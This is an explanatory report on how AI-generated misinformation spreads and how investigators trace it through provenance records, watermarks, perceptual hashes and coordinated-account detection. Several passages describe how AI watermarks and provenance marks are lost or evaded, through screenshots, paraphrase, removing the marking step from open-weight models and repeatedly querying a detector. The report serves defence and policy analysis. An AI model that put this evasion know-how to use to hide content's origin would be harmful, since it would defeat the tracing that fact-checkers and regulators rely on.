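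Links that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged links that still encouraged doubt about vaccines lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that the flagged links were more persuasive to people who saw them, but that people viewed the unflagged ones hundreds of millions of times. Many of the unflagged links came from respected news organisations. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that an accurate story about a healthy young person who died after receiving the vaccine did more damage than a fabricated post about microchips in it.

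So ranking posts by their labels, without considering how many people saw them, can put harms in the wrong order. A moderator who reviewed the most false posts first would have started with the posts about microchips.

Flagging may have caused part of the 46-fold gap, so the gap does not show that flags are useless. Facebook shows a post to fewer people once fact-checkers have rated it false, which probably kept views of some flagged links low. The study also measured intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour, although VaccineNation relays an estimate that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated without the sceptical content. The study covered only links, not videos, photographs or text posted directly on Facebook, so Allen and colleagues' total is more likely to be too low than too high. The missing photographs and videos are the kinds of post most like the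 bank picture.

Views can mislead too. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, examined 112 items that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, had investigated between January 2025 and March 2026. People had seen the items tens of millions of times in total. All were in some way false, and AI was at least possibly involved in them, though Full Fact had established this beyond doubt in only 33 cases. The team judged that 66 of the 112 had little or no potential to cause specific harm:

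- 17 were only slightly inaccurate;
- 19 were about something that did not matter;
- 24 had convinced too few people to have the effect in question;
- in the other 6, the people who believed the claim lacked either the means or the motive to act on it.

These are judgements from a risk model, so they are much weaker evidence than Allen and colleagues' experiments. But they include 24 items that did no harm because viewers didn't believe them. A responder couldn't learn that from the file or the view count and would have to read the replies.

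### How AI-made posts spread

Vosoughi and colleagues' data end in 2017, and the vaccine links date from the first months of 2021, so neither study covers posts made with today's image generators. The largest body of evidence on such posts comes from Community Notes, a feature that lets X users write corrections to misleading posts. X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

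Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 misleading posts with helpful notes from January 2023 to January 2025. Using a language model to classify the notes, they found 6,024 posts (7.33 per cent) whose notes described the content as AI-generated.

On average, the AI posts received 17 per cent more reposts and 40 per cent more impressions (views, including repeat views) than the other misleading posts. This raw comparison is unfair because the AI posts contained more pictures and videos and came from accounts with fewer followers. After allowing for topic, tone, media type, month and the author's account, the AI posts still had about 16 per cent more reposts, 19 per cent more likes and 12 per cent more impressions.

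The AI posts spread further although they were less convincing. The language model gave 76.8 per cent of them its lowest rating for believability, compared with 61.5 per cent of the other posts, and it also rated more of them as low in harm. AI posts were nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment. People may have shared many of them because they were funny or strange, in which case the extra impressions overstate the extra harm. The ratings are somewhat uncertain because the model knew that every post was misleading, though human coders mostly agreed with its choices when they compared pairs of posts.

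Drolsbach and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers one platform, includes only posts that users had flagged, and cannot show that using AI caused the additional spread. The restriction to posts with helpful notes may matter most. A post that hardly anyone sees is unlikely to get a note, and if AI fakes are harder to spot, they may need a bigger audience before somebody writes one. AI fakes that spread widely would then be over-represented in the data. Because every post in the data is misleading, the 16 per cent advantage is over other misleading posts and doesn't extend to AI content in general.

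*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, April 2026) supports part of this possibility. It gathered more than 150,000 pairs of posts and notes about misleading images and videos, including notes that X never displayed. AI-made images waited a median of 11.7 hours for their first note, compared with 9.4 hours for genuine images with false captions. If someone posted the bank picture at 8 a.m., that delay would put the first note at about 7:40 p.m., long after the news site had embedded the picture. Other users would still have to rate the note before X displayed it. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* found sizable drops in engagement after helpful notes appeared, but a note can't undo the views a post received before then.

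Chrysidis and colleagues also measured popularity by adding up each post's likes, reposts and replies, and they called the top 1 per cent in each month viral. AI-made images' share of the viral posts was 1.56 times their share of all posts, so in a month when they made up 16 per cent of the image posts, they would have made up about 25 per cent of the viral ones. The ratio was 1.25 for AI-made videos and 0.91 for genuine images with false captions.

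Likes accounted for much of the AI posts' popularity. Falsely captioned images and videos drew more reposts and replies relative to their likes than AI posts did, and reposts reach new followers in a way that likes don't. The count of viral posts therefore probably exaggerates how far AI images travelled. Most posts still used genuine material with false captions, which made up 60 per cent of the image posts and 76 per cent of the video posts.

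AI writing doesn't seem to be inherently better at spreading either. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for signs of AI and compared posts by the same author. A 0.1 rise in the score was associated with 1.5 per cent more reactions and comments. Ten ordinary features of the posts explained 92 per cent of that link. The most important was length (AI-assisted posts were longer, and longer posts did better), followed by the lack of links to other sites. The study is correlational, and its data contain no share counts, so it can't show how far the posts spread. Its detector also classed 6.6 per cent of posts from before ChatGPT as AI-generated.

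The amount of AI content is a poor guide to how much of it people see. In a sample of more than 5 million web pages, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that the share containing AI-generated text rose from almost nothing before 2022 to nearly 25 per cent by August 2026. The text was most common, and grew fastest, on the pages least central in the web's network of links, and was least common on the most central pages. Centrality doesn't measure readership, but it is very unlikely that a quarter of what people read contains AI-generated text.

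### Can anyone predict which post will spread?

A responder who could predict early that a picture would reach millions of people could deal with it before other complaints. *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025) appears to offer this kind of prediction. The study covered 5,660 posts from five Reddit communities, including ones for politics and conspiracy theories, and grouped them into 1,804 cascades, mainly by matching image addresses. Its best model predicted which cascades would score high on structural virality with an AUC of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect.

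The model relies on information that is not complete until a cascade has stopped spreading. Its strongest predictors, by a wide margin, were the number of posts in the whole cascade that the team's classifiers had flagged as misinformation and the number they had flagged as AI-made. A cascade with 20 flagged posts must contain at least 20 posts, so a high count means the cascade grew large.

The target is also flawed because Reddit often has no record of where a reposter found an image. In those cases, Chauhan and colleagues linked each post to the one immediately before it in time. This turns unrelated posts into chains, whose structural virality depends only on their size. In every category the paper reports, the average depth is exactly one less than the average size, as it would be if no cascade branched. For cascades with both misinformation and AI images, the average depth is 25.96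 and the average size is 26.96. But unbranched chains of that depth would have an average structural virality of at least 8.65, and the paper reports 7.14. The figures for depth and structural virality cannot both be right as defined.

"Early" means something different on Reddit than it does to a bank. The average time to the first repost ranged from about five days to 14 weeks (126 to 2,370 hours), depending on the category.

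A more modest result from the same paper is more useful. A model using only a single post's image and text identified the most popular fifth of posts with an AUC of 0.83 and an accuracy of 87 per cent. Always answering "not viral" would have been 80 per cent accurate, since four-fifths of posts were outside that group. The popularity score divides a post's votes and comments by its age. Chauhan and colleagues meant it to capture an early burst of attention, but the posts were on average more than three and a half years old, so the score mostly reflects their lifetime totals.

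A fair test would give the model only what was known an hour after the first post and have it predict the final audience. Juul's slides present a version of this as an open problem, namely whether researchers can tell, while two cascades are still growing, that they spread by different processes.

For now, a responder will probably do better to measure spread than to forecast it. The Community Notes study used repost times collected afterwards to reconstruct each cascade's depth, breadth and structural virality at 15-minute intervals. X records reposts as they happen, so it could take the same measurements for the bank picture while the branch is still open.

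## How can content be traced back to the model that made it?

X could use repost times to see where the bank picture is going, but not which AI model made it. The chatbot's maker needs to know whether its system made the picture, and the bank needs to know which company to call. There are four ways to find out: a signed record in the file, a watermark in the content, a fingerprint in the AI company's database, and a search of the company's logs.

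All four depend on something the company did when its model made the output. The detectors in the earlier tests don't, but they are often wrong. A signed record or a watermark can identify the maker with much more confidence, but only if the company added one.

### A signed record in the file

Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file that states how it was made and edited. The usual standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and people often call its records Content Credentials. C2PA's own word for the record is a *manifest*. When the chatbot makes the bank picture, its software would build one in four steps:

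1. It writes a set of short statements, such as the name of the program, the time, and a standard code meaning that a generative model made the image.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the image, a number that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel, and adds it to the statements.
3. It signs the whole set with the company's private key. A certificate from a recognised authority links that key to the company.
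4. It stores the signed manifest inside the image file.

Anyone who receives the file can check the signature against the certificate to see whether the statements have changed since the company signed them. Their software then recomputes the hash. If the result matches the recorded hash, the manifest belongs to this image. If somebody has retouched the image in a program that ignores C2PA, the hashes differ and the check fails.

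When a program that follows the standard saves an edited version, it writes a new manifest that lists the source files used. C2PA calls these *ingredients*, and each can have its own manifest, so a reader can trace a cropped picture back to the edited one and then to the original photograph. Such a list could have settled the case of the shopfront photograph that all 24 detectors failed on, but only if the person who altered it had used an editor that keeps one.

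A valid signature establishes who signed the statements, but the bank picture could have a valid manifest and still be published with a false caption. The signature is also reliable only if the key stays secret. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, requires companies to keep their signing keys confidential except where that is impractical, such as when an AI tool runs entirely on the user's own computer. A user who extracted the key from such a tool could sign any file in the tool's name.

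The bigger weakness is that the manifest is stored beside the picture in the file, so a screenshot copies the picture but not the manifest. C2PA's remedy requires the company to keep a copy of each manifest in an online repository, and either hide an identifier in the picture as a watermark or store a fingerprint of the picture. When a stripped copy turns up, software reads the watermark or computes the fingerprint, looks it up in the repository and retrieves the manifest. The hash in the recovered manifest won't match a screenshot, so somebody should compare the screenshot with the original before relying on the result.

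### Watermarks in pictures

A watermark is part of the content, so it goes wherever the content goes. To mark an image, software shifts many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. Some systems add the pattern to a finished image, and others build it in while the model generates the image. A detector can often still find the pattern after someone has compressed the file or trimmed an edge, although each alteration tends to weaken it.

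A watermark's brand no longer identifies the company whose model made the content. SynthID is Google's technology, but Southern (2026), in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*, reported in August that OpenAI was using it too, for images and audio, and was also attaching C2PA records to images. So the SynthID result on the Paris picture could not show which company's model made it, and Lead Stories needed OpenAI's own tool to find out.

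### Watermarks in text

A text watermark has to work through the choice of words, because text has no pixels to shift. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software uses a random number to pick one.

The best-known published method is the "green list", which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in 2023 in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Because the lists change at every step, no word is always green, and a reader is unlikely to notice the watermark. A detector with the key can rebuild every list and count the green tokens.

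People who write without the watermark also use green tokens, by luck. If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, a text of T tokens should contain about γT of them. The detector measures how far the real count lies above that, in standard deviations:

z = (green words − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If, for simplicity, each word counts as one token and γ is 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 words would have about 100 green words by chance. The standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, so a text with 130 green words has a z of 30 ÷ 7.07 = 4.24. Unmarked text would reach that count less than once in 50,000 tries. A text of 20 words with the same proportion of green words has 13, which gives a z of only 1.34. Unmarked text would have at least that many about 13 per cent of the time.

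With 65 per cent of words green, the formula reduces to z = 0.3√T. A text has to be four times as long to give twice the score, and it needs about 178 words to reach a z of 4. Editing and mixing lower the score quickly:

| Text | Words | Expected green words | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short marked message | 20 | 13 | 1.34 |
| Marked page | 200 | 130 | 4.24 |
| The same page after a person rewrites the second half | 200 | 115 | 2.12 |
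| The same page inside a human-written article | 2,000 | 1,030 | 1.34 |

Edits scattered through a text weaken the watermark more than rewriting half of it in one block. Each list depends on the word before, so changing one word also scrambles the score of the next. Replacing every second word would therefore, on average, remove the whole watermark, even though half the original words remain. The formula also assumes that each word's score is independent. When a text repeats a phrase, the same chance matches are counted each time, so a careful detector has to ignore repeats.

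### What Anthropic has disclosed about Claude's watermark

Anthropic now uses a different method to mark the text its Claude models write. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) identifies it as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Unlike the green list, which makes some words more likely than the model would have made them, Claude's watermark changes only the source of the random number used to pick each word. That number now comes from a secret key and the few words before. If "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, either can still appear, and someone with the key can check whether the choices across a long passage match those the key would produce. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves are as good as random for the players, but an observer who knows pi could work out afterwards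 where they came from.

The z-scores in the table therefore don't apply to Claude. Anthropic has not published its exact settings, and its public explanations give no error rates, so outsiders cannot say how long a passage has to be for reliable detection. The general rule still applies, because every method of this kind gathers evidence only where more than one word was plausible. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with a paragraph of 55 words, of which only eight could easily have been different. Seven of the eight match the key when the watermark is on, and four match when it is off. Unmarked text would match seven or more about 3.5 per cent of the time, which is too often to accuse anyone based on one paragraph.

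Some kinds of text offer few word choices, however long they are. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", there is only one right next word. Computer code also offers few choices, because the wrong term can break it. Anthropic expects code to carry less of a watermark than prose, and any watermark is most likely to be in the comments. Watermarking would therefore help an investigator tracing malicious software to a model less than it would help a teacher checking a long essay.

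The watermark identifies the model as Claude. Anthropic states that the watermark, the key and the credentials it attaches to files contain nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation.

### Fingerprints and the company's own logs

Fingerprinting leaves the output unchanged. In the sense the Code uses, a fingerprint is a perceptual hash, a short string that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses a file. The AI company computes one for each picture its model makes and stores it in a database. When a suspicious picture arrives, the company computes its fingerprint and searches for close matches. This works even if someone has stripped the picture's metadata, because the company keeps the fingerprints itself, but heavy editing can defeat it. The company also has to choose how close a match must be. A stricter threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more copies.

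People also use "fingerprint" for the faint statistical traces that one generator leaves in all its pictures. The Code calls the search for these traces *forensic detection* and makes it optional, because the drafters judged that the technique wasn't yet mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements. Forensic detection is a form of output classification in which the label is a model's name. Like other output classifiers, it has trouble keeping up with new generators.

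Searching logs is the most direct method. If the chatbot's maker has kept the outputs, it can look for the bank picture among them, or search for a distinctive sentence if the artifact is text. The Code suggests logging for text and fingerprints for sound and images. A log can also contain the account and the prompt, which the other three methods usually leave out. For the bank picture, that would lead to the person who typed the request. If the person used another company's app built on the same model, the log may lead only to that company, which would then have to search its own records.

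All of this depends on the logs existing. Under the Code, companies may choose to keep fingerprints or logs, but these cannot replace a signed record or a watermark. Logging under this provision must cover only output data and last a limited time, with deletion afterwards, and the Code creates no general commitment to keep prompts. The drafters had privacy in mind, and as a result the Code lets each company decide whether to use the method most useful for finding a person. Because logs may be deleted, an investigator who wants a search should ask for it quickly.

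### What European law requires

Until 2026, companies could mostly choose whether to mark AI output. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as AI-made. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to give providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December.

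The Code of Practice sets technical requirements for meeting this duty. Its drafters concluded that no single technique was good enough for most content, so companies that sign the Code must use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. The Code exempts very short text but requires a watermark on anything over 200 tokens, although the drafters accept that detection will be less reliable than for long documents. By the green-list calculation, the watermark evidence in an unedited passage becomes convincing at roughly 200 tokens, so a little editing is enough to make a passage of that length unconvincing.

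The Code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, concludes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the description of signed metadata. The Code requires companies to record whether an output is AI-generated or manipulated, but only encourages them to record the system's name, the company's name and the time of generation. The metadata could therefore show that a picture is AI-made without showing which model made it.

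Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 50 also binds companies that don't sign. According to the European Commission, they have to show national authorities by other means that their marking is adequate. The Commission's list of signatories, updated on 18 November (European Commission, 2026), has 266 names, and 103 of them signed the section for AI providers. Those 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Neither xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, nor the image company Midjourney is on the list.

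Companies mark their models' output differently. Anthropic applies its marks worldwide because it has found no lasting way to limit them to one region. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed supported models from Claude Opus 3 to the newest, Claude Fable 5.2. Google has used SynthID on text from its Gemini models since 2024. In August, according to Southern, OpenAI listed no marking for text. By signing the Code, it has committed to adding one.

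China acted earlier, and since September 2025 its rules have required both visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated images, audio and video (Rijo 2026, *AI disclosure label*). With two of the world's largest markets requiring marks, unmarked outputs from big commercial services should become unusual, so the remaining gaps are in content from other sources.

### How marks go missing

Suppose the chatbot did everything the Code requires, and the bank picture carried a signed manifest and a watermark. The user posts the picture to a social network, which recompresses it. If the network's software discards the metadata, every later copy will lack the manifest. The Code encourages but does not require signatories that run online platforms or search engines to preserve metadata, and it doesn't cover networks that haven't signed.

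A network can also keep the manifest but not use it. Rijo describes four steps in labelling: a model's maker embeds a mark, a publisher declares the AI content, a platform detects the mark, and the platform displays a notice. TikTok began reading Content Credentials and automatically labelling imported posts in May 2024. If a network skipped detection or display, people scrolling past the bank picture would see no label, even if the chatbot's maker had marked it correctly.

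Content from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is harder to trace. The software that picks each word also adds a text watermark like Claude's, and a person who runs that software on their own computer can remove that step. Building a mark into the model's weights makes removal harder, but further training can weaken it. For open-source releases, the Code calls only for a note in the documentation advising users not to strip the metadata. Someone who wanted to start a bank run and had read briefly about watermarks would probably pick an open-weight model.

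Some commercial models also have gaps. Six older Claude models may not carry the text watermark reliably when a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. Paraphrasing text from any model, translating it with another program or mixing it with other writing weakens the watermark. Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, but questions whether text with every word replaced is still AI-generated. That question hardly matters for tracing, because the rewritten text would still contain the false claim about the bank.

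A missing mark therefore shows very little. The content could be human work, the output of an unmarked or old model, or the output of a marked model that lost its mark when someone took a screenshot. People who want to hide where content came from are also more likely to remove the mark.

### When a mark misleads

A watermark can also overstate a model's role in producing a text. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, objects that Claude's watermark covers text the model only corrected, although the AI Act exempts ordinary editing such as grammar fixes. Another part of Article 50 lets a publisher run a wholly AI-written article without a visible label if a person reviews it and takes editorial responsibility.

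Anthropic responds that the watermark affects only the words Claude chooses. In a lightly proofread letter, nearly all the words are the writer's, and Claude's corrections will often be too few to detect. This is a fair reply for light proofreading but not for translation, where Claude chooses every word and the result carries a full watermark even if a person wrote the original. If Claude translated a refugee's testimony into English, the translation would test as AI-processed, and a hostile reader could present that as proof of fabrication. Anthropic says a positive result is a sign that Claude may have processed the text and warns that it doesn't establish authorship.

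Images have had the same problem. In May 2024 Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label that appeared on real photographs retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill. After photographers complained, Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July. Someone hostile to a photographer could create this confusion on purpose by making a trivial change to a real photograph in an AI editor and circulating the marked version. The Code requires companies to test how well their marks resist copying and tampering, which would catch some forgeries but wouldn't help here, because the mark would be authentic.

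### Who can run the check

Files are easier to trace than text. Anthropic's *Check if content is made with Claude* is a free web page that reads the C2PA record in an image, video or sound file, and OpenAI and Google offer similar checkers. Anthropic's page cannot detect the watermark in text, but the company has a separate detector for that in private preview. It is open to regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers and similar bodies, and to some businesses that have to check their own Claude output.

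If the rumour about the bank had been a 400-word message instead of a picture, the bank might not qualify to run the test itself, because it would be checking somebody else's text. It would then have to find a fact-checker or a regulator to run it. The Code permits this restriction for plain text until better detectors are available, because unreliable results could mislead the public.

Security is another reason. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that AI companies keep both detectors and keys under tight control. Someone with unlimited access to a detector could edit a text and retest it until the watermark disappeared. Someone with the key could write a false confession in a rival's name and make it test as Claude's work. This secrecy also makes it hard for outside researchers to measure how often the detectors are wrong.

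An investigator with an unknown artifact also has to guess whose detector to try. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to fix this, for example with a shared checking service or a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. Until then, a responder may have to submit the bank picture to one company after another, and negative results still won't rule out the companies that offer no detector.

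### Why an origin does not give a route

Even if the bank picture keeps its watermark through every repost and the right detector finds it, the responder learns only which company's model made the picture and, with a log search, perhaps which account asked for it. The watermark doesn't show where the other copies are, because the company added it before any copies existed and it is the same in every copy. An ingredient list can show what somebody combined to make a file, but not what people later make from it.

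A mark helps trace how content spreads only if someone scans many places for it and records where and when they found it. If all of a company's output carries the same mark, the scan also can't single out one item. Suppose a social network checks 10 million images in a day, and 400,000 carry the chatbot's mark, including 900 copies of the bank picture. A scan for the mark returns all 400,000. To find the 900, the network needs a watermark with a separate identifier for each picture, like those that can recover a lost C2PA manifest, or it has to compare the pictures themselves, as investigators do when they match hashes. Claude's text watermark has no such identifier, so nobody can use it to tell one user's essay from another's.

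Scanning on this scale also brings back the base-rate problem. With the green-list method and a cut-off of z = 4, about 1 in 30,000 unmarked texts would be flagged by chance. A newsroom that checks ten documents a week can ignore that, but a network that checks 10 million unmarked posts a day would get more than 300 false matches, and each would appear to identify a particular company's model.

For privacy reasons, the Code largely prevents companies from using their detectors to track how content spreads. Otherwise, if fact-checkers in five countries submitted the same picture on the same morning, the company that runs the detector could infer that it was spreading. Companies have to delete submitted content immediately after the check, keep at most minimal traffic records for security, and use the content only for detection, with narrow exceptions. Anthropic's file checker runs in the user's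 browser, so Anthropic never receives the file. The Code does provide for a signed copy of each result, with a hash of the content and a timestamp, which the person who ran the check can download. A responder could collect these from several newsrooms and learn a little about where and when the picture appeared.

Social networks are in a much better position, because they hold the copies and the posting times. The Code encourages AI companies to get their detectors built into such services, but it doesn't require any network to run them.

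## How do investigators follow copies from one platform to another?

A social network can look for copies of the bank picture without knowing which model made it. If the bank sends in one copy, the network's software can compare it with everything else users upload. A second network can do the same, and the search can still work after a screenshot has removed the signed record and weakened the watermark.

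### Comparing pictures by their codes

The comparison uses perceptual hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that AI companies can keep of their models' pictures. One open system is PDQ, which turns a picture into 256 bits, each a 0 or a 1. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced its release, along with a similar tool for video. pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), the documentation for one version of it, sets out the calculation:

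1. The software shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels and converts it to shades of grey.
2. It smooths the result and reduces it to 64 by 64 pixels.
3. It describes this small picture as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and keeps the 256 broadest.
4. It gives each pattern a 1 if its strength is above the median and a 0 if it is not.

Most of the fine detail is gone by the third step, so recompressing a picture usually changes only a few bits. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their codes differ, which is called the Hamming distance. Here is an invented example with codes of 16 bits:

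| Picture | Code | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | 0 |
| Recompressed copy | 1011 0110 1110 0100 | 2 |
| Unrelated photograph | 0110 1011 0010 1001 | 9 |

The copy differs from the original only at the sixth and sixteenth bits. For the full 256 bits, Meta recommends treating two pictures as a match if they differ at 31 bits or fewer, about 12 per cent. If every bit were random, two unrelated pictures would differ at about 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8, and would practically never differ at only 31. But many real pictures share patterns, such as a bright sky above a darker street, so false matches are more common than this calculation implies. Meta also recommends discarding the code of any nearly blank picture, because it has too little detail to compare.

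The software misses some copies. A screenshot that includes the caption, the reply buttons and the phone's toolbar has a different overall layout from the bank picture alone, so its code may be more than 31 bits away from the original's. The software can check for mirrored and rotated copies by computing eight versions of the code. But if the user asks the chatbot for a second picture of the same queue, that picture will have a new code, and searching for the first code won't find it.

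A match also shows only that two pictures look alike. The copy of the bank picture in a fact-checker's article debunking it would match as well as any repost. The tolerance that lets the software ignore compression may also hide small edits. The shopfront photograph and the version with two vehicles removed could easily fall within 31 bits of each other, although one is genuine and the other is fake, so somebody has to look at the surrounding post before deleting anything.

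Investigators can use a hash to find copies only of material that someone has already identified. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material, has 3,224,085 hashes on its list, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. Its staff create each hash after assessing an image or video as child sexual abuse, and companies then block uploads that match.

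### Lists and leads that companies share

A file can't show whether the person in it consented, so StopNCII.org lets that person make the judgement. UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Marks Major Milestone in the Fight Against Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse* explains that someone who fears an intimate image will circulate can create a hash of it on their own device. Participating platforms then look for matches without having to view the picture first. By November 2025 the service was protecting 2 million images, 97 per cent more than in 2024, and had supported over 785,000 cases, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). Bluesky was among the latest networks to join.

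The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs a similar service, Take It Down, for sexual images of people under 18. A US law of the same name requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent.

NCMEC also collects companies' reports of suspected child abuse, but the number of reports is a poor measure of spread. It received 21.3 million reports containing more than 61.8 million files in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*, compared with 36.2 million reports in 2023. The drop doesn't necessarily mean less abuse, because large platforms have been able to bundle reports about one viral item since 2024, as NCMEC's Yiota Souras explained in testimony to Congress. A bundle still lists every user and incident, so it records who shared the item on that platform, but it adds far less to the total than separate reports would.

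Sharing a list only works if companies compute their codes in the same way. In 2025, 37 members of the Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, used Microsoft's PhotoDNA, 21 used Safer Hash from the non-profit Thorn, and 13 used PDQ. A company that runs only PDQ cannot use a PhotoDNA code, which is one reason many companies run several systems.

The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme lets companies share more than hashes. A company that finds child sexual exploitation on its own service can send other members a *signal*, which is information that may help them find related activity on theirs. According to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*, a signal can be the hash of a known image, a web address, a codeword, or details of an account that has been approaching children. Each company that receives a signal investigates it under its own rules, and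 Lantern does not trigger automatic bans.

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 signals for that year: 574,702 web addresses, 369,230 hashes, 32,729 keywords or AI prompts, and 6,941 pieces of account information. The account signals were under 1 per cent of the total, but the cases in the report suggest they can be very useful. In one, Meta passed on leads from an investigation that began with a police request. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to find 18 accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material, and Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts. Hashes would have been little use to Block because payment records don't contain the pictures.

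Companies reported that Lantern's 2025 signals led them to act against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content, beyond any action already taken by the company that sent the signal. These are minimum figures, because reporting is voluntary and only 26 companies reported. They also can't be used to calculate how many signals led to no action, because one signal may expose several accounts.

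The number of AI-related signals rose from 327 in 2024 to 5,641 in 2025. All of the 2025 signals were web addresses, most commonly for "nudify" services that turn ordinary photographs into nude ones. The increase therefore mostly reflects companies sharing the locations of tools, and is little evidence of how far the tools' output spread.

Lantern had 31 member companies at the end of 2025 and now has 35, including OpenAI. Of the 31, only five connected their own software to it, while 22 used its web interface, which suggests a lot of manual work. Manual work may suit an investigation that lasts weeks better than a rumour that peaks within hours. Lantern accepts only signals about child exploitation, and StopNCII accepts only intimate images, so the bank would have to send its picture to each network separately.

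### Finding accounts that work together

An operator with 200 accounts could start the rumour about the bank by having each account post a different picture of a queue with a differently worded caption, and no two hashes would match. Chung, Chaddha and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience*, expect such variety to weaken detection that relies on recognising known content. They recommend looking for fake behaviour instead of fake accounts, partly because operators now use old accounts taken over from real people.

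*Coordinated inauthentic behaviour* means accounts working together while hiding who runs them. Researchers usually search for it by linking accounts that post the same items, giving more weight to rare items, discarding the weaker links, and then inspecting the clusters that remain.

The weighting matters because sharing a popular link is weak evidence that two accounts are connected. In the simplest version, a link's weight is the natural logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared it. Among 10,000 accounts, a news story that 5,000 of them shared has a weight of ln 2, or 0.69. An obscure page that ten of them shared has a weight of ln 1,000, or 6.9. To compare two accounts, the software multiplies their weights for each link they have in common, so the obscure page adds about a hundred times as much to their similarity as the news story.

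Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, applied this approach to posts about the US election from May and June 2024. Links work the same way everywhere, so the team could compare an account on X with a channel on Telegram. They kept accounts that had shared at least ten different links, ignored the most common links, and raised the cut-offs for similarity and connectedness until only tightly connected groups remained. A separate test looked for near-identical wording within one day on the same platform. Together, the two tests flagged about a thousand accounts:

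| Platform | Accounts, pages or channels | Posts | Flagged as coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 178,379 | 6,021,428 | 764 (0.43%) |
| Telegram | 15,537 | 4,309,880 | 233 (1.5%) |
| Facebook | 6,137 | 46,310 | 25 (0.41%) |

Most of the connections between platforms joined X and Telegram. On Telegram, about 1 per cent of accounts were coordinated, but they posted nearly half of all links to Russian state-affiliated websites. The link test and the text test found almost entirely different accounts, with an overlap of 1.3 per cent on Telegram, 0.5 per cent on X and none on Facebook. An investigator who looked only at links would therefore have missed nearly all the accounts coordinating through text, and vice versa.

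AI-written text did not reliably indicate which accounts were coordinating. Flagged accounts posted more of it than ordinary accounts on Telegram, less on Facebook and about the same amount on X.

Coordinated accounts also aren't necessarily deceptive. All 16 Facebook accounts that the text test flagged had ties to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American news network. A media company's pages have an ordinary reason to post the same text, so this coordination may not be inauthentic. The study also left out images and video, so its method would not cover the bank picture. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) uses shared images as well as links, hashtags, similar text and reposted accounts, but it covers only X.

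A more basic objection is that this kind of search nearly always finds something. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, point out that clustering methods return groups even from random data. They tested 26 operations with known member accounts. In nearly every kind of activity, they could extract a group significantly denser than chance, whether or not it matched the real operation. A dense cluster is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't establish that an operation exists.

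One proposed method tests each pair of accounts against what would happen if the two acted independently. The result depends on what counts as independent. On the morning of the bank rumour, thousands of strangers might repost the same picture within minutes because it was news. A test that allows for each account's daily habits would flag these reposts as suspicious unless it also allowed for the picture's popularity. Iannucci and colleagues found that this choice changed how detectable most kinds of coordination appeared to be.

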